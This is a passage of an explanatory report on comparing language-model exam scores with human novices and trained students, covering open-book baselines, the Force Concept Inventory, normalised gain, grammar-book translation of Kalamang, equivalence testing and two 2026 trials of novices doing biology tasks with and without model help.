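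On questions about categories, the same page of notes helped GPT-4o more than it helped the postgraduates. GPT-4o's score rose from 26.6% with one example to 65.2% with the notes added. The statistics postgraduates went from 0 correct answers out of 26 to 6, and the other postgraduates went from 1 to 0. But on correlation questions, the notes lowered GPT-4o's score from 69.1% to 61.3%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra information can confuse a model on tasks it already handles well.

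They also suggest that people and models could work well together because their mistakes differ. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the human error profile comes from only six people.

### A course exam with the internet allowed

The StatQA researchers controlled what everyone could consult, but comparisons based on real courses are often less clear. *Results and implications for generative AI* (Hersh and Fultz Hollis, 2024) compared six models with 139 students in an introductory health informatics course at Oregon Health & Science University. All the students took ten multiple-choice quizzes, and 51 also took a final exam with 33 short-answer questions.

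During the final exam, students could use the course materials and the internet but couldn't contact anyone. They had up to four hours and took 162 minutes on average. Hersh and Fultz Hollis don't say what students could consult during the quizzes. To test the models, Hersh and Fultz Hollis pasted the questions into each model's ordinary web page without any course materials. One of the models was Microsoft's Copilot with Bing, a search engine, but the paper doesn't report whether any of the models searched the web, so it's unclear whether they were taking an open-book exam.

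| Test-taker | Quiz average | Final exam |
|---|---|---|
| Student at the 25th percentile | 73 | 76 |
| Median student | 81 | 85 |
| Student at the 75th percentile | 90 | 89.5 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 88 | 76 |
| Mistral Large | 83 | 82 |
| Copilot with Bing | 88 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85 | 88 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 81 | 91 |
| Gemini Pro | 85 | 91 |

All six models scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles of students on the quizzes. The paper's summary gives the same range for the final exam, but two models scored below the median student on it and two scored above the 75th percentile. The final is the part where we know students had books, so even the 2024 models could match or beat many students with open books.

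Hersh and Fultz Hollis also mention that students may have used chatbots. ChatGPT was already available when the students took the course. If some of them asked it for answers, the human baseline partly measures a language model. Any open-internet baseline collected now has the same problem unless the tester bans chatbots and can enforce the ban.

### Searching outside one's own field

The internet helps much less when people lack the background to use it. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that its creators called "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that skilled people from outside a question's field scored 34%, despite having web access and spending over 30 minutes. Experts scored 65%, and guessing would give 25%.

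The exact gain from half an hour of searching is unknown, because nobody reports a score for the same non-experts without the web. The gain was nine points if they would otherwise have guessed at random, and less if they already knew something about the subject. The questions were written to be hard to answer by searching, so the result doesn't show that the web is useless for ordinary exams, or for novices in the biology trials discussed later.

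These human scores often appear next to those of current models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models on its *GPQA Diamond* because scores are so close to the maximum. Both use Diamond, a 198-question subset. Artificial Analysis gives 65% and 34% as the human scores on Diamond, while Zollicoffer and colleagues give them for the full set. This matters because Diamond keeps only questions that most non-experts got wrong, so any non-expert score on it would be low by design.

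### When a book helps

A book turns a wrong answer into a right one only if it contains what the question needs, the test-taker finds it in time, and the test-taker can apply it. As a rough formula,

open-book score = C + (1 − C) · L · F · A,

where C is the closed-book score. L is the share of the missed questions that the book could settle, F the share of those for which the test-taker finds the right passage in time, and A the share of those passages that they apply correctly. The formula leaves out questions that people get wrong because the book misled them, and questions they never reach because they spent too long looking things up.

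In the invented results for the geology exam, the untrained bookkeepers scored 30% without notes, 65% with a textbook and 85% with the right passage supplied. Supplying the passage recovered 55 of the 70 missing points, so L · A is about 0.79. The textbook recovered 35 of those 55, so F is about 0.64. Having to search the textbook lowered their score by 20 points, and they still missed 15 points when given the right passage.

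In the St. Louis experiments, all three factors were close to 1 because the answers were in a short passage, people had as long as they liked, and the questions needed little beyond reading. GPQA tried to keep the factors low for anyone outside the field. In StatQA, people had a single page of notes. To find the right line, they mostly had to recognise the type of question, and they often failed to do so.

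Question writers can influence each factor. Davies and colleagues recommend leaving out obvious search terms, for instance by giving a patient's haemoglobin level instead of calling the patient anaemic. In geology, "Which mineral fizzes at once in cold dilute acid?" is a lookup question. A harder version could describe a pale stone worktop that vinegar has dulled, and ask which mineral it probably contains. The answer to both is calcite, but for the second the test-taker has to realise that vinegar is an acid before the textbook's page on acid tests is useful.

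Peh and colleagues describe how the US National Assessment of Educational Progress, which faced a similar problem when it allowed calculators, classifies mathematics questions by whether a calculator is irrelevant, optional or necessary. A tester could classify questions the same way for a textbook and report a separate score for each category.

Giving everyone a book can bring untrained people level with trained ones on lookup questions but leave them further behind on questions that take training to understand. In St. Louis, people did equally well with the passage whether or not they had read it before. In StatQA, the statistics postgraduates' lead grew from 5 points to 19 once everyone had notes. Lipner and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction among physicians. Their questions separated strong from weak candidates slightly better when candidates could use UpToDate.

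## Testing novices before and after instruction

The statistics postgraduates made better use of a page of notes than postgraduates from other subjects, but their courses may not be the only reason. People who choose to study statistics were probably good at mathematics before they started. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the same people before and after a course.

The score before instruction shows how far people get with general education, everyday experience and guessing. The rise after instruction shows what they learned during the course. Suppose students score 70% at the end of two courses, but started at 65% in one and at 25% in the other. A model that scores 70% on both tests matches trained people on both, but only its score on the second test shows that it can answer questions people normally need a course to answer.

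### The Force Concept Inventory

Physics teachers have for decades tested students before and after instruction with concept inventories, which are tests of the main ideas in a subject. The best known is the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), a set of 30 five-option questions about force and motion. One question concerns a head-on collision between a large truck and a small car. The two exert equal forces on each other, but *AI and the FCI* (West, 2023) reports that before the course, nearly 75% of students in one American class thought the truck exerts more force.

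*Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (Madsen, McKagan and Sayre, 2014) explains that developers write such questions by interviewing students and turning their most common mistakes into wrong options, worded as the students put them. These options are so attractive that students often score well below what instructors would expect from guessing. A novice's low score can therefore reflect firmly held wrong ideas as well as missing knowledge.

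Madsen and colleagues advise teachers to give the test before covering any of the material and again at the end of term, under supervision and with the same wording. Because classes start at different levels, physics teachers usually report the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved:

g = (after − before) / (100 − before).

A class that goes from 40% to 70% gains 30 of a possible 60 points, so g is 0.5. A class that goes from 80% to 90% gains only 10 points, but g is also 0.5 because it could have gained at most 20.

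Normalised gain also corrects for blind guessing. Suppose people know a share *k* of the answers and guess the rest, with a chance *c* of being right. Their score is k + (1 − k)c. If a course raises *k* from k₁ to k₂, the score rises by (k₂ − k₁)(1 − c), so with five options it shows only four-fifths of the improvement. In the normalised gain, the factor (1 − c) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, which leaves (k₂ − k₁)/(1 − k₁). On the FCI the cancellation is only approximate, because the wrong options attract people and so their guesses aren't blind.

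Researchers calculate a class's gain either by averaging the students' individual gains or by using the class's average scores, and the two methods can give different results in small groups. If one student goes from 20% to 40% and another from 80% to 95%, their individual gains are 0.25 and 0.75, which average 0.5. But their average score rises from 50% to 67.5%, a gain of 0.35. A report needs to state which method it used, particularly if its human baseline has only a handful of people.

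### One university, two courses

The largest set of results in this section comes from the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Comparing large lecture mechanics curricula using the Force Concept Inventory*, Caballero, Greco and colleagues (2011) tested more than 5,000 students in two versions of the introductory mechanics course. One followed the traditional sequence of topics. The other, Matter & Interactions, concentrated on a few general principles and had students predict motion by computer. The gains below are calculated from the averages.

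| Course | Before | After | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 71.3% | 0.44 |
| Matter & Interactions | 47.4% | 59.3% | 0.23 |

Students in the two courses started at about the same level and had similar grades and admission test scores, but their scores after instruction were quite different. A comparison that used only the later scores would therefore have two figures for "students who have taken mechanics", and a model that scored 65% would be above one and below the other.

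The lower gain doesn't show that Matter & Interactions was a worse course. The course spent less lecture and homework time on the ideas in the FCI, and this difference matched the difference in scores. The FCI also predates the newer course and was designed around the traditional one. A score after instruction therefore depends on both the quality of the teaching and how closely it fits the test.

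### ChatGPT takes the FCI

West gave the FCI to ChatGPT in early 2023. The model could only read text, so West described the figures in words and left out seven questions for which this would have changed the task too much. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered 15 of the other 23 correctly, which is 65%, or 50% if the omitted questions count as wrong. The median among 415 students at the end of a semester of college physics was 56%, so ChatGPT scored either somewhat above the typical student or slightly below.

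West judged ten of ChatGPT's 23 explanations fully correct, five nearly correct and eight badly confused. In one question, a ball on a string is moving north when the string breaks. ChatGPT correctly stated that the ball would continue in a straight line along the tangent, but then said the tangent pointed east and chose an answer in which the ball curves west. A few weeks later, GPT-4 answered 22 of the 23 questions correctly.

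Scores on the full 30 questions since then don't rise steadily, because testers have presented the questions in different ways:

| Model | Form of the questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text, with figures described | 50% |
| GPT-4 | Text, with figures described | 93% |
| GPT-4o | Images of the questions | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | Repeat of the GPT-4o test | 86% |

The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from West's follow-up, *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (2023). The other two come from *Whither A.I. tutors in physics?* by Reid and Galloway, who asked each question ten times. GPT-4o probably did worse than GPT-4 because it had to read the diagrams itself.

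A much larger test supports this explanation. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o images of questions from 54 inventories in 35 languages. It answered 81% correctly when there was no picture and 79% when the picture was unnecessary, but only 49% when the picture was needed. It beat the average student after instruction in every subject except laboratory skills. This is less impressive than it sounds, because test developers choose questions of medium difficulty, on which students average around 50%. As Kortemeyer and colleagues point out, beating the average student on such a test broadly means scoring above 50%. They also note that they compared absolute scores, whereas the usual practice is to measure gains.

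In *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks* (2025), 15 models scored from about 21% to 76% on 102 questions with pictures.

The newest results come from an inventory that was not yet public when the models took it. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) used 21 questions, many with drawings, about how motion looks to different observers. Each model answered every question 30 times.

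| Test-taker | Average |
|---|---|
| 267 first-year physics students, after instruction | 62% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 85–86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% |

Some questions produced complete failures that the averages don't show. One question was how fast a drone appears to move to someone on a boat, given a drawing in which the drone flies at right angles to the boat's path. About 84% of students correctly answered that it appears faster. GPT-5.2 without reasoning got it wrong all 30 times because it misread the directions in the drawing, although it then applied the physics correctly. With reasoning, it scored at most 13%. The models did far better than students on some other questions. On one, listed in an item-by-item table in the study's preprint, only 30% of students were right, while all three models were right every time.

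The wording of the questions also affected scores. The students took the test in Italian, and the models received an English translation. On one question, changing "comoving" to "attached" raised GPT-5.2's score from 3% to 80% when it ran without reasoning. Tufino and colleagues report the higher figure in their main results.

These students took the inventory only after instruction. We know that the models outscored people who had taken the course, but not how much the course contributed to the students' 62%. On the FCI at Georgia Tech, for example, students scored nearly 50% before instruction, which was most of their final score.

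### Why a model's score isn't a gain

A student who scores 65% after a course may have scored 40% before it, which is a normalised gain of 0.42. ChatGPT's 65% has no pre-course score to compare it with, because ChatGPT took no mechanics course between two tests. ChatGPT scored 60% on the FCI in *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023), which explains that it took the test only once because it would learn nothing from doing the course assessments.

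If a model's starting point is its score before any training, its gain covers everything it has learned, including how to read English. A model with random weights would get about 20% by chance if a program forced it to pick an option, so a later score of 65% would give a gain of 0.56. That figure would be hard to compare with a student's gain over one semester, because the student starts the semester with years of experience watching objects fall.

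In a follow-up, West treats GPT-3.5 as a student before instruction and GPT-4 as the same student afterwards. The rise from 15 to 28 correct answers out of 30 gives a normalised gain of 0.87, more than twice the average for interactive physics courses. West calls the comparison "somewhat inapt". GPT-4 is a new model, not GPT-3.5 after instruction in mechanics, so the gain measures the difference between two models.

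A tester might also try to create a "before" score by asking the model to answer like someone who has never studied physics. West tried this with the truck question. GPT-3.5 kept giving the expert answer until West stated the role both before and after the question, and GPT-4 never changed its correct answers. Even a convincing imitation would only measure how well the model can reproduce the mistakes novices tend to make, not how it would perform without having learned physics.

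A model's score is still easy to interpret when both human scores are available. In the invented geology exam, the model scored 40 points higher than the untrained person without notes and 10 points lower than the trained student. These differences compare the model with people at two stages of learning, but they don't measure how much the model learned.

### What would count as teaching a model

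To measure a model's gain, a tester has to give it material to learn from and compare its scores with and without that material. Of the three common ways to do this, only further training removes the material before the test, as happens when people are taught.

| Method | What changes | Is the material there during the test? | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on a textbook | The model's weights | No | A course, then a closed-book exam |
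| Textbook in the prompt | The prompt | Yes | An open-book exam |
| Worked examples in the prompt | The prompt | Yes | Practice questions left on the desk |

Further training is the closest equivalent to instruction in form, but it doesn't guarantee much learning. In the experiment by Ciosici and colleagues, T5 gained only three points from training on textbook chapters. If a student learned so little from a course, people would probably suspect poor teaching.

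Putting a textbook in the prompt is easier to arrange, and the model can use it immediately, but the model retains nothing from it in a new conversation. The book also has to fit in the model's context window. *Cartridges* (2025) notes that one set of language-learning materials, with a long extract from a grammar, a word list and some sample sentences, was too long for the context window of the Llama 3 models.

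Worked examples often show a model what kind of answer the test requires without teaching it the subject, as in Lampinen's study of nested sentences. But when the subject is completely new to the model, the examples can contain most of what there is to learn.

### A graduate course from its slides

One comparison used a graduate course in conceptual modelling, in which students learn to plan simulations of things like the spread of a disease. In autumn 2023, the students took five quizzes with 28 questions in total, most of them open-ended. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet later answered the same questions, once without course material and once with the readings and slides in the prompt. The instructor graded students and models alike. The table shows how often an answer earned full marks.

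| Test-taker | Without course material | With course material |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 82% |
| Students who took the course | – | 62% |

Claude's normalised gain was 0.40 and GPT-4o's was 0.71. These figures are closer to a true before-and-after comparison than West's, because the same model answered the same questions with and without the slides. Both models scored well below the students without the slides, but with them GPT-4o overtook the students and Claude came close. A tester who ran only one condition could therefore have reported either result, depending on which condition they chose.

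The models still had the slides available when they answered, so their second score is an open-book score. The students have no score from before instruction, and some of them may already have known a good deal about modelling when they enrolled. The models may have learned new ideas from the material, or they may have learned which terms and level of detail this instructor wanted. Their answers became about a quarter shorter and more specific to the course, which fits both explanations. With 28 questions, each one is worth 3.6 points, so the gap between Claude and the students could easily be due to chance.

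Newer models may need the slides less. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 were given only a minimal prompt and beat the class average on both the midterm and the final in a related subject.

### A language from one grammar book

Few subjects are absent from a model's training data. Kalamang, a language of Indonesia, is nearly absent because almost nothing online is written in it. Tanzer and colleagues (2023) used it for the benchmark *Machine Translation from One Book*, in which models translate between Kalamang and English using a grammar, a word list and some translated sentences. One person who didn't speak Kalamang did the same task with the same kind of material, and early models did fairly well by comparison.

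Most later studies score the translations automatically with chrF, which measures how closely the short sequences of letters in a translation match those in a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. A related measure, chrF++, also counts matching words and pairs of words. A good translation can score well below 100 if it uses different words from the reference, so normalised gain makes little sense and the plain difference in scores is more informative.

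Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested which parts of the grammar book helped. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the whole book, only its translated examples and word pairs, or only its explanations. The scores are in chrF++.

| In the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
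| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The book's explanations helped when the model had nothing else, but added little to the examples. They added nothing when the model translated into English. When it translated into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone, but the difference fell to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues added a word-by-word analysis to the examples. The examples with this analysis were less than a quarter of the book's length.

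They also trained a small translation model on the book's example sentences. When translating into Kalamang, it came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book in its prompt. Further training can therefore work about as well as putting material in the prompt, at least when the material consists of examples of the tested task. T5 may have learned so little partly because its textbook chapters explained American government but contained no true/false statements to practise on. Researchers are still working on ways to train models to retain what written explanations teach, and *SIEVE* (2026) uses the Kalamang grammar as one of its tests.

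A later model did better with the same kinds of material. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), GPT-4.1 had a chrF score of 17.4 with no material, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with translated sentences and 58.2 with both. We can't compare these scores directly with the Gemini scores, because chrF++ usually gives lower figures.

The Kalamang studies have a convincing "before" score for the models, but their human baseline is weaker. One person can't show how much people vary, and someone trained in linguistics would probably get more from a grammar written for linguists than the average reader would. Aycock and colleagues also object that the person could learn from the test sentences while translating them, and that each test had only 50 short, easy sentences. In a later evaluation by Google's Gemini team, the human translator rated both their own translations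 and the models', which could have biased the ratings. The person and the model may also have learned from different parts of the book. Gemini relied mainly on the examples, but nobody tested the person with the examples alone.

### What else can raise or lower the second score

People may improve on a test just because they have taken it before. They remember some questions, think about them afterwards and know how to pace themselves. Teachers limit this by collecting the question papers and not giving out the answers. A better safeguard is a second group that takes the test twice without taking the course:

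effect of the course = (rise in the taught group) − (rise in the untaught group).

If bookkeepers who took a geology course improved their test scores from 30% to 80%, and others who only repeated the test improved from 30% to 34%, the course added 46 points rather than 50. The untaught group's gain also includes anything people learned elsewhere between the tests. Practice is easier to rule out with a model, because a tester can start a new conversation for each run.

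If weaker students miss the second test, the average can rise without anyone learning anything. At Georgia Tech, students in the traditional course took the second test in an optional evening session, while Matter & Interactions students took it in a compulsory laboratory class. In the classes with both scores, 63% of the traditional students who took the first test also took the second, compared with 87% of the Matter & Interactions students. This difference would make the traditional course look better than it was if the missing students were weaker. However, Caballero and colleagues calculated gains only from students who took both tests, and the traditional course stayed ahead when they allowed for earlier grades and test scores, so dropout is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Their gains don't show how much the students who missed the second test learned.

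Teachers who know the questions may teach to the test, deliberately or not. Students then learn to answer those 30 questions without learning much about forces in general. Madsen and colleagues therefore advise teachers to keep the test secure and give it a dull title, such as "mechanics survey", so that students don't look it up. They also warn against making the second test part of the final exam, since scores rise when more is at stake. If only the second test is graded, the class will seem to have learned more than it did. Reworded questions can help detect narrow preparation in people, and Reid and Galloway used them to check whether ChatGPT simply knew the FCI.

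The length and quality of the course also matter. Even within Georgia Tech's traditional course, final averages ranged from 61% to 80% between classes, partly because the students started at different levels and perhaps partly because of the lecturers. A model that outscores people who have watched an hour of video may score well below people who have completed a semester of laboratory work.

Finally, people forget what they learn. Georgia Tech gave its second test in the last week of class, when students' knowledge was probably near its peak. A year later, their scores might be much closer to their scores on the first test, while a model's weights stay the same until its developers change them. Testing students right after a course makes sense for comparing a model with people who have just finished it, but measuring what former students still know at work requires a third test months later.

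## What it means to call a model comparable to a novice

Suppose a language model scores 32% on a geology exam, and people who have never studied geology average 30%. A developer might report that the model is "comparable to a novice". Readers could take this to mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence:

| What a reader may take it to mean | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model and novices have the same average score | Results from the same test, precise enough to rule out a large difference |
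| They make the same mistakes | A comparison of their answers, question by question |
| They would learn equally well | Scores before and after teaching, for both |
| The model is as useful, or as dangerous, as a novice | A trial of the work itself |

Similar scores for a model and a group of novices support only a claim about their average performance. Even to support that claim, the tester has to allow for guessing, measure the difference between the scores precisely and use a test of suitable difficulty.

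### Correcting for guessing

With blind guessing, the expected score is s = k + (1 − k)c, where *k* is the share of answers known and *c* the chance of a lucky guess. Rearranging this gives

k = (s − c) / (1 − c).

On four-option questions, *c* is 0.25, so a score of 40% implies *k* = (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20. The test-taker knew about 20% of the answers and got another 20% right by guessing.

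The correction can make two scores look much further apart. A novice who scored 30% on the same exam knew about 7% of the answers, so the test-taker who scored 40% knew three times as many.

The formula assumes that people either know an answer or have no idea, which is rarely true. Someone who can always rule out two of the four options, but never choose between the other two, would score 50% and, by the formula, would count as knowing a third of the answers. On tests like the Force Concept Inventory, where the wrong options attract beginners, *k* can be negative.

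Dividing by 0.75 also increases the margin of error. On a 40-question exam, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, which becomes 20 points after the correction. The test-taker may have known anywhere from almost none to nearly 40% of the answers.

### When two scores count as equal

Suppose the model scores 4 points higher than the novices, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to +12. The interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Because it includes zero, the difference isn't statistically significant. This doesn't show that the model and the novices are equally good, because a 12-point lead for the model fits the data too.

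To show that the scores are equal for practical purposes, the tester needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that will still count as "comparable". With a margin of 5 points, the whole interval has to lie between −5 and +5. The interval in this example doesn't, so the result is inconclusive. Other intervals would support other conclusions:

| Interval for the model's lead, in points | Is there a difference? | Is it within 5 points? |
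|---|---|---|
| −4 to +12 | Unclear | Unclear |
| −2 to +3 | Unclear | Yes |
| +1 to +4 | Yes | Yes |
| +6 to +14 | Yes | No |

Equivalence tests conventionally use a 90% interval, which here would run from about −3 to +11 and lead to the same conclusion.

Small studies have wide intervals, so they often find no significant difference even when the true difference is large. At scores near 40%, a tester would need about 290 answers from each side to get an interval as wide as −4 to +12. If the model and the novices were truly equal, the tester would need about 1,650 answers from each side for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. Both figures are for independent answers, so a study in which a few people each answer many questions would need more.

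The tester has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that fits them. The right margin depends on the purpose of the comparison. A safety tester may only need to show that the model isn't much better than novices, even if it is worse. That tester can ignore the lower end of the interval and check whether the upper end is below +5. In the example the upper end is +12, so the tester still can't rule out a worrying lead.

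### Tests that are too hard

A very hard test makes all weak test-takers look alike, which researchers call a floor effect. A simple model of test scores shows how this happens. It gives the chance of a right answer as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* the difficulty of the question. The table shows the expected number of right answers out of 40 for three people of different ability. The last column adds the points they would gain by guessing if the hard questions had four options.

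| Ability (θ) | Moderate test (b = −1) | Very hard test (b = 4) | Very hard test with four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| −1 | 20 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| 0 | 29 | 0.7 | 10.5 |

The three people get clearly different scores on the moderate test. On the very hard test, each would probably get at most one question right. If that test were multiple choice with four options, each would average about 10 right by guessing.

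A floor effect can also make an equivalence test uninformative. If a model and a group of novices both score close to zero, the difference between them is tiny and its confidence interval is narrow, so the interval fits within almost any equivalence margin. A developer could therefore appear to show that a model is comparable to a novice just by choosing a hard enough exam. The result is informative only if novices score clearly above the floor and the exam distinguishes weaker novices from stronger ones.

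### Equal totals, different mistakes

Suppose an exam has 20 recall questions and 20 application questions, all with short written answers, so guessing hardly matters. If a novice gets 10 of each kind right, and a model gets 18 recall questions and 2 application questions right, both score 20 out of 40.

If the model and the novice could both consult a book of facts, they might correctly answer half of the recall questions they had missed. A book of worked problems might do the same for the application questions.

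| | Novice: recall + application | Model: recall + application |
|---|---|---|
| No book | 10 + 10 = 20 | 18 + 2 = 20 |
| Book of facts | 15 + 10 = 25 | 19 + 2 = 21 |
| Book of worked problems | 10 + 15 = 25 | 18 + 11 = 29 |

The novice scores higher with the book of facts because the model already knew most of the facts. The worked problems help the model more, if it can follow them, because it had missed more of the application questions. With both books, they would tie again at 30. Someone who saw only the two scores of 20 couldn't have predicted these results.

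To compare error profiles, a tester can count the questions that the novice and the model both get right or both get wrong. Two test-takers who each get half the questions right will agree on about half of them by chance. The novice and the model in the example would agree on about 20 of the 40 questions, so despite their equal totals, they show no sign of a shared error profile. The tester should also compare the kinds of mistakes they make, since these differed between people and models in StatQA.

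### Learning from the same starting point

A novice and a model that both score 30% on a first test may have very different normalised gains after teaching. The model's gain also depends on whether it gets further training or only a textbook in its prompt. "Equal capacity to learn" therefore has no clear meaning until the tester says what kind of teaching counts and when the second test takes place.

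People's scores can be just as misleading about what they have learned if they have a model to help them. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes an experiment with 573 consultants. Some were given ChatGPT, and training in how to use it, for data science tasks that were outside their skills and that ChatGPT couldn't solve alone. They scored higher than the other consultants on all three tasks, though not as high as expert data scientists. Afterwards, Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the consultants who had used ChatGPT were any better at technical questions without it. Their higher scores came from having the tool, so a tester who wants to know what people have learned has to test them without it.

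### Which novice?

"Novice" can describe people who would get very different scores. On a biology exam, a physics graduate might score 45% and a member of the public 28%, though neither has studied biology. The physics graduate can probably read a graph, work out a concentration and rule out an absurd option. A model that scored 36% would do worse than one novice and better than the other.

Two biology trials published in 2026 recruited quite different people. Zhang, Knight and colleagues recruited ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds to answer the written and multiple-choice questions in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Their fields included English, film and communications, although one was taking a master's in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience. A separate group of 47 people who could program and had scientific or technical backgrounds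 did the coding tasks.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) accepted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. They lacked laboratory practice, but many of them would not be novices on a written biology exam.

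How researchers recruit people also affects who takes part. Hong and colleagues advertised around Boston, including at local universities, and needed people who were free for eight weeks of the summer, which probably favoured students. McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to report how many people were in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, and how they were recruited. Readers can then at least tell what kind of novice a model is being compared with.

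### Biology questions with a model's help

Both trials measured what novices could do with language models, which is a much more direct measure of a model's usefulness or danger than its own score. Researchers call the improvement in people's performance "uplift". In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, everyone worked on a computer and could search the internet. In one condition, people could also use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ten people who answered written questions alternated between the two conditions from task to task, while each programmer worked in only one. People had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

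After statistical adjustment, novices averaged about 5% accuracy with the internet alone and over 17% with models as well, an increase of about 3.4-fold. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). It compares the odds of a right answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

The novices without models scored close to zero on some tests. On a virology test, they scored 5.1%, compared with 27.7% for those with models. Questions in this format list 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. Tossing a coin for each statement would succeed about 6% of the time with 4 statements and 0.1% with 10, so 5.1% may not be far above guessing. On one of the three coding tasks, both groups scored zero, so we can't tell from that task whether the models helped.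 To get around the near-zero scores on the multiple-choice tests, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct. The novices with models did better on this measure too.

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. On the virology test, the experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. The result shows that novices with models can get more of these questions right than experts working quickly without them, but not that the novices have equal expertise.

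The gap between the novice groups disappeared on one long task. People with models averaged 53.4% and those without averaged 58.2%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for this task. They suggest that this changed the task from finding the right literature to interpreting it, so the models helped less.

This explanation is plausible and fits what happens when a book contains the answer, but the trial didn't test it, because nobody did the same task without the paper. The task also differed from the others in its format and in who attempted it. Some models refused to answer, and the instructions for people left out a required part, so the markers had to ignore that part. With only about 15 people taking part, finding no overall difference between the two groups is weak evidence that they were equal. The novices with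 models scored higher on one of the task's six parts and lower on three others.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it. Hong and colleagues tested the work itself in a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets help. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attended 39 four-hour laboratory sessions and attempted five tasks that represent steps in producing a virus. The researchers gave them objectives and equipment but no instructions or teaching beyond safety training.

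All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. In one group, 76 people could use only the internet. In the other, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

The trial's preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to models multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but it didn't show that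 they were equal.

The same result looks much more precise in percentage points. The counts give a difference of −1.4 points, with an interval of roughly −10 to +7, which would just fit within a margin of 10 points. It fits because hardly anyone in either group succeeded, the floor effect again. When success is this rare, a margin set as a ratio is more informative. Still, the interval in points does rule out very large effects. METR (2026), a research organisation that employs one of the trial's senior authors, gives a rise of 15 points as an example of an effect that would matter in a future trial. An effect that large is unlikely for these novices, tasks and models.

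Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The observed rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Less demanding measures give some evidence that the models helped:

| Measure | With models | Internet only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | P = 0.759 |
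| Cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
| Steps within tasks that more people completed | 21 of 22 | 1 of 22 | No single test |

The significant result for regular attenders is weaker than it looks, because the analysis excludes people based on what they did after random assignment and is one of several comparisons. The 22 steps also aren't independent, since nobody reaches a late step without passing the early ones. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial can't confirm it.

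Few people expected such low success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the main outcome:

| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

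The forecasters' figures are medians. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, although only 17 virologists took part. By then, according to METR, o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. o3 was also one of the models the novices could use in the laboratory. Even specialists evidently found it hard to predict from a model's exam score what a beginner would achieve with it.

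### Why a model's score differs from the help it gives

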